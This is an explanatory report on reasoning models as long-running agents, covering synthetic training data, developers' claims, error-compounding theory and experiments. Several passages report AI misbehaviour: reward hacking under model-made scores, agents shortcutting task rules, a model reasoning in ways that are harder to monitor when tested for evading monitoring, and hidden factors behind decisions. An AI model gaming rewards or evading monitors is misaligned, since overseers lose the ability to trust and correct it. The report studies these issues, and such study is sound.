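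The system produced 1,535 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, attempted each one twice, and the researchers kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. These averaged 52.8 turns of action and response, compared with fewer than 16 in each of nine earlier collections. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model, on these attempts to make TerminalHorizon-27B. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 46.8% to 60.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which covers office automation.

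STaR kept only successful attempts, but Zou and colleagues also kept failures they considered instructive. A language model reviewed each attempt without seeing the final score. It judged whether the agent had responded to evidence, and it rejected attempts that relied on leaked answers or got round the task's rules. The teacher model completed only half of a sample of 100 tasks, yet 93% of all its attempts passed this review, so many of the training examples must be failures. These failures can show an agent how to recover from a mistake, but their quality depends on the reviewer's judgement.

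The researchers then gave the original and the trained model the same four research problems, with up to 12 hours for each. Scores are out of 100 and come from test cases that neither model could see while it worked.

| Problem | Original: score | Original: hours | Trained: score | Trained: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a warehouse robot's routes | 14.6 | 11.42 | 39.7 | 12.00 |
| Estimating friction on a seabed | 27.4 | 1.12 | 48.2 | 12.00 |
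| Playing the number game 2048 | 37.5 | 1.28 | 45.3 | 12.00 |
| Combining 3D scans of a scene | 21.9 | 0.20 | 49.0 | 12.00 |

On the 3D scans, the original model stopped after 12.1 minutes. It had invented its own measure of quality, which rewarded agreement with a single view of the scene, and it judged its high score good enough to submit. The trained model scored 0.989 out of 1 on a measure with a similar flaw, but then checked which views its points came from, tested its method on a view it had left out, and found that parts of the scene were missing.

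Working longer does not explain every difference. On the robot problem, the original model worked for more than 11 hours and found a solution almost as good as the trained model's best. It then removed the part of the program that produced the improvement and submitted a much worse version, whereas the trained model kept its best solution.

The original model already reasoned well, scoring 93.3% on the 2024 AIME, but that skill had not been enough to make it keep working or protect its best work. Training on long examples seems to have helped with both. But each model attempted each problem only once, and the comparison did not include a harness that sent the original model back to work whenever it stopped early. The trained model also used the full 12 hours every time, so the test does not show whether it could tell when further work was pointless. This matters because V3.2 often checked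 its own work so many times that it ran out of context window.

### Is a reasoning model most valuable as a teacher?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and others have suggested that a reasoning model's main value may be the data it produces for its successor. A model that reasons at length can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered quickly. A checker picks out the correct solutions, and the next model learns from them to solve such problems more reliably or with less computation. Given as much computation as the first, the new model can then solve harder problems and produce better data. If this works, a model too expensive for everyday use could still be worth the cost to its developer.

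DeepSeek's computing figures support part of this argument. Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 took about 5,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours used for that data and for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero and R1. Once a reasoning model exists, producing worked solutions with it takes little computation. DeepSeek also used this method for V3.2. It first trained specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and search, then used their output to train the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that models trained on this output were only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

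The argument also depends on a supply of problems hard enough to teach the next model something. An experimental predecessor of V3.2 generated the general tool-use tasks. On a sample of 50, it solved only 12% at the first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%. So a model can create checkable problems that it cannot reliably solve itself.

There is much less evidence that the gains continue from one generation to the next. STaR stopped improving after a number of rounds. R1's small students learned from a much larger teacher, which helps produce cheap models but does not improve the best one. V3.2 needed more reinforcement learning to catch up with its own specialist models. These results are good evidence that reasoning models are valuable teachers, but they do not show that teaching is worth more than the work the models do for users, because they do not compare the two.

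### Where the loop breaks down

The loop depends most on its checker. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it used model-made scores, with helpfulness scores rising while performance on programming-contest problems fell. A developer who used those scores to select training data would pass the same bias on to the next model. A model that compares an answer with a reference is more reliable, but according to *DeepSeek-R1*, this works best for answers of a phrase or a sentence and poorly for long pieces of writing.

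Some subjects have no dependable way to check answers, so developers rely on people or models instead. For R1, people prepared or verified some of the examples. In V3.2's general training, a model scored each answer against criteria written for that prompt. Human work is expensive and model-made scores are prone to reward hacking, so synthetic data remain most plentiful where answers are easy to check.

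Repeated filtering can also make a model's methods less varied. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often, one correct 90% of the time and the other 60%. If each new model copies the mix of methods in the solutions that pass the filter, the more accurate method's share rises to 60% after one round, 69% after two and 88% after five. Average accuracy improves, but the model gradually loses the other method, which may be the only one that works on some unusual problems. The experiments in which reinforcement learning lowered pass@k suggest this risk is real.

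Varying the tasks only partly diversifies the training data. Zou and colleagues used a planning agent to find work that their existing tasks did not cover, and their collection spans 25 professional fields. But the same teacher model produced every solution, so the student was trained on only one model's way of working.

Synthetic practice works well for teaching an agent to try a tool, read the result, change its plan and keep the best version of its work. Developers can also exclude examples of forbidden shortcuts, as Zou and colleagues did. Synthetic practice works less well for teaching an agent when to stop and ask. In the trip-planning and command-line tasks, the instructions contain or point to everything the agent needs, and the score depends on the finished result. An agent trained on these tasks gets a lot of practice at finishing without help, but little at recognising when a person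 would want to approve the next step.

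## What developers say reasoning models are for

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it expected new uses "in science, coding, math, and related fields". Its evidence came mostly from exams and contests, and the announcement doesn't mention agents. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, recorded soon after the release, Brown said reasoning helps with problems that reward longer thought, such as a Sudoku, but not with recalling the capital of Bhutan. Akkaya had seen cancer researchers use o1 as a brainstorming partner, but added that "the model cannot do the research itself".

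OpenAI also presented the chain of thought as a safety aid. A model that reasons can consider the company's rules before it answers. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, an early version of o1 responded safely 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also hoped that staff could "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that it was manipulating a user. This monitoring works only if training doesn't teach the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought to follow its policies. It showed users a summary instead of the raw text, and acknowledged that competitive advantage was one reason for doing so.

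### The turn to agents

Three months later, Google made agents the focus of its pitch. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai announced a "new agentic era" of models that could "think multiple steps ahead, and take action on your behalf, with your supervision". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Gemini 2.0 is the next chapter for Google AI* (2024) that people want a system to complete tasks for them as well as give them information.

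Google presented reasoning as only one of several capabilities behind its agents, along with planning, built-in tool use, faster responses and the ability to handle images and long documents. It also promised close supervision. Project Mariner, its experimental browser agent, could act only in the tab the user had open and asked for confirmation before buying anything.

Anthropic released a reasoning model and a coding agent on the same day in February 2025. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced a model that could either answer at once or reason first, in a mode the company calls extended thinking. Anthropic had optimised the model "somewhat less" for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses use language models for. Claude Code was meant to let developers delegate "substantial engineering tasks", though Anthropic also promised to keep them "in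 the loop at every step".

Anthropic's post *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) described "action scaling", the ability to keep calling tools and responding to the results until an open-ended task is complete. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over the previous model grew as both took more steps. The model also played the video game Pokémon Red over tens of thousands of interactions and defeated three of the game's bosses, whereas Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins. Anthropic credited extended thinking and agent training together, so neither result isolates the effect of reasoning.

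Anthropic was more doubtful than OpenAI about the chain of thought as a safety aid. It showed users the raw chain of thought, partly so they could check the model's answers. But its research suggested that models "very often make decisions based on factors that they don't explicitly discuss", and Anthropic concluded that monitoring the text could not support strong arguments about safety. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's practice of hiding the text. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude 5 and later models reason by default, but developers see the thinking only if they ask for it.

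In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could "agentically use and combine every tool within ChatGPT". It called them a step towards a ChatGPT that can "independently execute tasks on your behalf". OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the models how and when to use tools. A model asked how California's summer energy use would compare with the previous year's could search for utility data, write a program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. OpenAI expected most such answers to take less than a minute.

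Chinese developers soon described much longer runs. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as "built as a thinking agent" and able to make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row "without human interference". Moonshot said it had scaled up both the amount of reasoning and the number of tool calls. A few weeks later DeepSeek launched *DeepSeek-V3.2*, its first model to reason while using tools, under the slogan "Reasoning-first models built for agents!"

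OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as trustworthy as well as capable. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the company told customers that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", citing a test in which the model never went beyond its authorised target. On a companion page for businesses, it wrote that giving AI access to their systems "requires confidence in how it will act".

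OpenAI also said that in Codex, its coding product, Astra can send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points but waits for a reply on consequential decisions.

The companies were therefore promising different kinds of autonomy. Moonshot claimed that its model could make 200 to 300 tool calls unaided. Google promised limited freedom to act under a person's supervision. OpenAI argued that customers could give Astra more freedom because it was less likely to take actions they hadn't requested.

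By then, the written reasoning had become less useful as a safety aid. In tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have difficulty concealing the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would hold back further scaling if its ability to monitor models fell below a certain level, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

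### An automated researcher

OpenAI has also set dates for automating its own work. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had done so. It uses "intern" to mean a system that works under people's direction on clearly specified research problems, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

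The definition requires a system to be highly capable without help, but it leaves people in charge. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company reports that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but it does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation have, because research has many other bottlenecks.

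OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on safety, but adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement by AI desirable. Anthropic has focused on helping outsiders see how far AI research has been automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators working inside the company check the figures.

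### A limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on the capability they were selling. Pachocki suggested on 22 November that developers measure progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all N tokens, and perplexity is calculated from the loss:

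loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training, where a lower loss means better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means the average uncertainty about the next token went from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

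Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

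Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who argues that perplexity captures improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, a compute limit lets them train a more capable model, whereas a perplexity limit still stops them at the same point. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

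In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because the plan ties each further step to a safeguard. But enforcement is a weakness, since The Rupture Brief found no role for outside verifiers in either of OpenAI's essays.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that turns a language model into a reasoning model. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

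| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released without reasoning training, has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140. The larger rise, from 133 to 140, came when Anthropic added extended thinking.

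These figures are good evidence that post-training, together with the extra test-time compute it makes useful, can add a great deal of capability. They do not show how much each contributes, and a general index does not measure how long an agent can work alone.

Kaplan worried mainly that a limit on pre-training alone would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reward hacking is one reason to take the warning seriously. Developers could also shift the loss figure by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Because each company tests on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

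Kaplan proposed using several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's plan already allowed for "other measurements", so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give loss. This matters a lot for reasoning models because o1 would have counted as no more advanced than GPT-4o under a limit based on loss alone.

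### Selling points and small print

A launch announcement is good evidence of what a company was trying to build and what it trained the model to do. DeepSeek's slogan about agents, for example, matches its heavy use of practice tasks for agents, and OpenAI's account of how it trained o3 explains why the model could choose its own tools. Announcements are much weaker evidence that reasoning caused an agent to perform better, because the company is selling the product, chooses which tests to publish, and usually changes the model, the training and the harness at the same time.

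Moonshot's figure of 200 to 300 tool calls measures how long its agent can keep going, not how difficult a task it can finish. On its search tests, Moonshot allowed up to 300 steps with up to 24,000 tokens of reasoning at each, or up to 7.2 million tokens per question. The version on its chat website had fewer tools and took fewer turns, and Moonshot warned that users might not get the same results.

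DeepSeek released V3.2-Speciale alongside V3.2 and said it had "maxed-out reasoning capabilities". This version reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming contests, but it could not use tools, so DeepSeek's strongest reasoning model was not available as an agent.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning to handle unfamiliar environments. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed to match real use more closely. The harness may account for some of the score.

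Developers' statements deserve more weight when they make a product harder to sell. OpenAI had little commercial reason to report that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Anthropic had little to gain by casting doubt on the visible reasoning it had just launched.

The notes to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet announcement show that Anthropic got its main result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, with extended thinking switched off. The model solved 63.7% of the 489 problems that ran on Anthropic's systems, using a command line, a file editor and a "planning" tool in which it could write down its thoughts. Making several attempts in parallel and selecting the best raised the score to 70.3%. Anthropic credited extended thinking with a notable boost in mathematics and science. Because the better coding agent and the new reasoning mode arrived together, customers could easily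 have assumed that the mode was responsible for the improvement in coding.

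## The theory that errors compound, and a laboratory test of it

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. In slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this makes language models "doomed". He reasoned that if each token a model writes has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a talk at Harvard a year later, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

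### From step accuracy to task length

The same argument applies to the steps of a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The horizon H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate s:

p^H = s

H × ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, an agent with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the horizon is 693 steps. When accuracy is high, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

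Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula. When accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the horizon doubles each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277, even though progress seems to be slowing on a test of single steps. Small gains in accuracy could therefore explain the steady doubling that the evaluation group METR has measured in the length of tasks agents can finish.

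Checking can have the same effect as better accuracy. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors before moving on. Only 0.1% of its steps then stay wrong, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. In theory, then, reasoning extends what a model can do unaided, because a chain of thought gives it room to check each step.

Checking can also spoil correct steps, just as revising a finished answer can make a right answer wrong. If checking repairs nine in ten errors and spoils 0.1% of correct steps, the horizon is 348 steps. If it spoils 1%, the horizon is 63 steps, slightly shorter than with no checking.

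Nine in ten is also a generous assumption. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models that rely only on their own judgement do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it, and sometimes make it worse. Training helps on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tests that reward step-by-step work, but less often on a test of logical pattern-matching. On one set of visual puzzles, the reasoning models' recovery rate was 23%. If an agent repaired 23% of its wrong steps and spoiled none, a horizon of 69 steps would grow only to about 90.

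### Three assumptions and a half-life

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy stays constant throughout the task, and that the agent never corrects itself. In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The algebra is undisputed, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) argues that the open question is whether errors are independent and irreversible in systems that check their work.

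Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a version of the formula for whole tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the length of task it completes 50% of the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

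Ord's model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be reliable. Tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and tasks it completes 99% of the time should be about one seventieth as long. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data, and took the good fit as a hint that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

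Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data used a more flexible curve. In it, the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent has about a 20% chance of completing a task four times as long as its half-life, compared with 6% under a constant risk. But it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks about 1,160 times shorter than its half-life.

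Even this revised conclusion may result from mixing tasks of different difficulty, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks overall. If the same constant risk applied to all tasks, the agent would complete 20% of two-hour tasks. It completes 36%, because nearly all its successes are now on easy tasks. The risk seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for curves like those fitted to METR's data, a good fit cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task. Researchers have to look at the individual steps to find out how the risk changes during a task.

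### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built a task to test only how well a model carries out steps. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The named words provide the plan and the dictionary provides all the knowledge needed, so any mistake is a failure to carry out instructions.

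In the first test, models received one word per turn and had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant.

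Accuracy might have fallen because the text was growing longer, or because the models' own mistakes were leading to more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers in the conversation history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors "self-conditioning", and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

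Switching on thinking in the Qwen3 models removed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Neither did telling models to check their previous total, and the checking used up the context window and introduced new arithmetic mistakes.

It is unclear how much of the thinking models' advantage comes from reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer rather than continue a pattern. But the software also deleted their old chains of thought after each turn, while the models that Sinha and colleagues had only asked to reason kept theirs. Limiting how much of the history an ordinary model could see also improved its accuracy, so part of the benefit may come from managing the context well, which the harness does.

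A harness can also repair errors directly. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, keep a ledger that included a running count of the records. He then raised one count in the history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When the harness repeated the true count before each message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. This harness had the right answer, which a harness on a real task often would not.

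In a second test, Sinha and colleagues gave all the words in a single turn and measured the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps. R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, handled more than 100 steps. The table shows the results for four other reasoning models, with the error rate per step that the compounding formula implies.

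| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

By the same calculation, V3 made an error in more than 5% of steps and R1 in about 0.2%, which is more than the tenfold improvement in the theoretical example. Much of the improvement probably comes from R1 being able to write down intermediate totals, since V3 without a chain of thought had to produce the sum at once. When Sinha and colleagues had a Gemma model spend the same number of tokens on parallel attempts and a majority vote instead of a chain of thought, it improved only a little.

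Even with thinking on, however, a model's accuracy can fall as a task gets longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. A reasoning model may therefore resist its own past errors and still do worse on early steps because the whole task is longer.

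### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Three months before the running-sum results, a team at Apple reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about long tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

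Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 with V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on the largest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way and might be facing a fundamental barrier.

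Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to carry it out. Under the compounding formula, this could look like a collapse because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with 99.7% accuracy per move would solve 91% of five-disk puzzles, 46% of eight-disk puzzles and 5% of ten-disk puzzles.

The best support for this reply is *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026). They gave three reasoning models a simple rule for each move of a ten-disk puzzle and asked for only the first part of the solution. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves, although the models only had to apply the rule. Accuracy fell in a similar way on most of their other tasks, including reversing lists and multiplying numbers.

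But p^t did not fit their results well. They propose that small errors in how a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens build up together until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If p^t also gave 63% at 100, it would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Under their formula, accuracy therefore stays near perfect for longer and then falls more steeply.

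Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of Apple's experiment. Models sometimes deliberately stop partway through a long list of moves, and one wrote that it would do so "to avoid making this too long". This could explain the falling effort, though an agent that stops early still hasn't finished its task. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they usually succeeded. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard exercise that models have probably seen in training, so this is weak evidence of general reasoning ability.

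Apple's results are harder to dismiss on River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who can be left together. Lawsen points out that the versions with six or more pairs have no solution, so failing them is not evidence against the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves, and it typically went wrong after about four. Neither small compounding errors nor a token limit can explain that. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. The argument that models fail at execution rather than planning is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but it does not show that they can plan reliably in general.

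### What a running sum leaves out

Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work in the real world. An agent repairing software also has to decide which steps to take, and several plans may be equally good. The laboratory task is harsher than real work in one respect, because it counts a run as failed from the first wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. A programming agent can break a test, read the error message and undo the change.

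In other respects the laboratory task is much easier. A wrong total is easy to detect, but a badly chosen filter in a data analysis may produce a plausible table that the agent uses for hours. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that build on such results without re-examining them and patch later steps while the original mistake remains. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, attributes between 52% and 69% of models' wrong turns to problems of this general kind, such as forgetting earlier results or restoring the wrong version of the data. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from a wrong result it had produced earlier. Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agents on three more realistic tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, although they had to decide by eye which steps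 counted as mistakes.

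## Experiments that vary reasoning in agents that use tools

In the running-sum task, the model has all the information it needs from the start, but an agent has to find much of its information by acting. A longer chain of thought may therefore improve the agent's next action or just delay it. Researchers have switched reasoning on and off in several kinds of agent while keeping the tools and tasks the same. Reasoning helped agents that answer research questions, but it often worsened the performance of agents that serve customers or choose tools from a large catalogue. In a simulated home, it improved some skills and harmed others.

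### Planning and delegating

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gains. The experiments used Qwen3 models with thinking on or off. Either a single agent used all the tools, or an orchestrator (a model that plans the work) gave tasks to three sub-agents that searched the web, ran Python code and read files.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with thinking off and then on. For the orchestrator, only the planning model's thinking changed. GAIA contains questions that require several tools, and MuSiQue contains questions whose answers combine facts from several documents.

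| Model and tools | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no tools | 4.8 → 8.5 | 4.0 → 6.0 | 44.9 → 50.0 | 18.3 → 36.7 |
| 8B, using tools itself | 15.2 → 21.8 | 10.5 → 13.0 | 39.9 → 45.5 | 20.0 → 40.0 |
| 8B orchestrator with sub-agents | 12.7 → 23.0 | 11.0 → 14.0 | 42.4 → 58.6 | 20.0 → 55.0 |
| 32B, using tools itself | 20.6 → 23.0 | 8.0 → 15.0 | 47.0 → 60.1 | 28.3 → 45.0 |

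Much of the AIME gain depended little on tools, since thinking raised the 8B model's score by 18 points without them. On GAIA, however, thinking added 3.7 points without tools, 6.6 when the agent used the tools itself and 10.3 when it delegated. The larger gains with tools suggest that reasoning also improved how the agents used them, although 10.3 points is only 17 of GAIA's 165 questions.

The effect of thinking also depended on which model did it. When only the sub-agents thought, the GAIA score rose from 12.7% to 15.8% and each question took about six seconds longer. Thinking by the orchestrator added only 0.6 seconds, because it cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. A sub-agent has little to plan because its job is narrow, such as running one search, whereas the orchestrator decides whether a search is worth making. That decision matters on GPQA, where tools lowered the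 8B model's score when thinking was off because search results overrode its correct knowledge.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate form of planning. Its controller goes through four stages before it assigns any work: it reviews what the agent has learned, proposes next steps, judges which are worth taking with the remaining budget, and writes instructions for the workers. The researchers compared it with a simpler controller that used the same workers but chose each action in a single call. The comparison tests how an agent organises its decisions, not whether the model writes a chain of thought.

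With the largest budgets, the four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, across three models and four benchmarks. The workers had tools in only one of the benchmarks, ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. On ProgramBench, the four-stage controller raised the share of hidden tests passed from 63.7% to 71.5% with GPT-5.5, from 65.3% to 67.2% with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 46.9% to 48.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

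Some of the GPT-5.5 gain may come from making more model calls. The simpler controller stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, whereas the four-stage controller used most of them. With Opus, however, extra calls alone helped little. As the budget grew, the simpler controller roughly doubled its calls, from 376 to 768, and gained only 2.6 points. Planning can also lower the score. With Opus and a budget of 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for the simpler one.

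### Reasoning that the customer never sees

Agents that serve customers depend on the customers' decisions as well as their own. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested such agents with simulated customers, using shop and airline tasks from the benchmark τ-Bench and phone-assistant tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox. Each agent had a "think" tool that only records a private note, and in one condition the agent had to use it before every step. The table shows success rates without and then with forced thinking.

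| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
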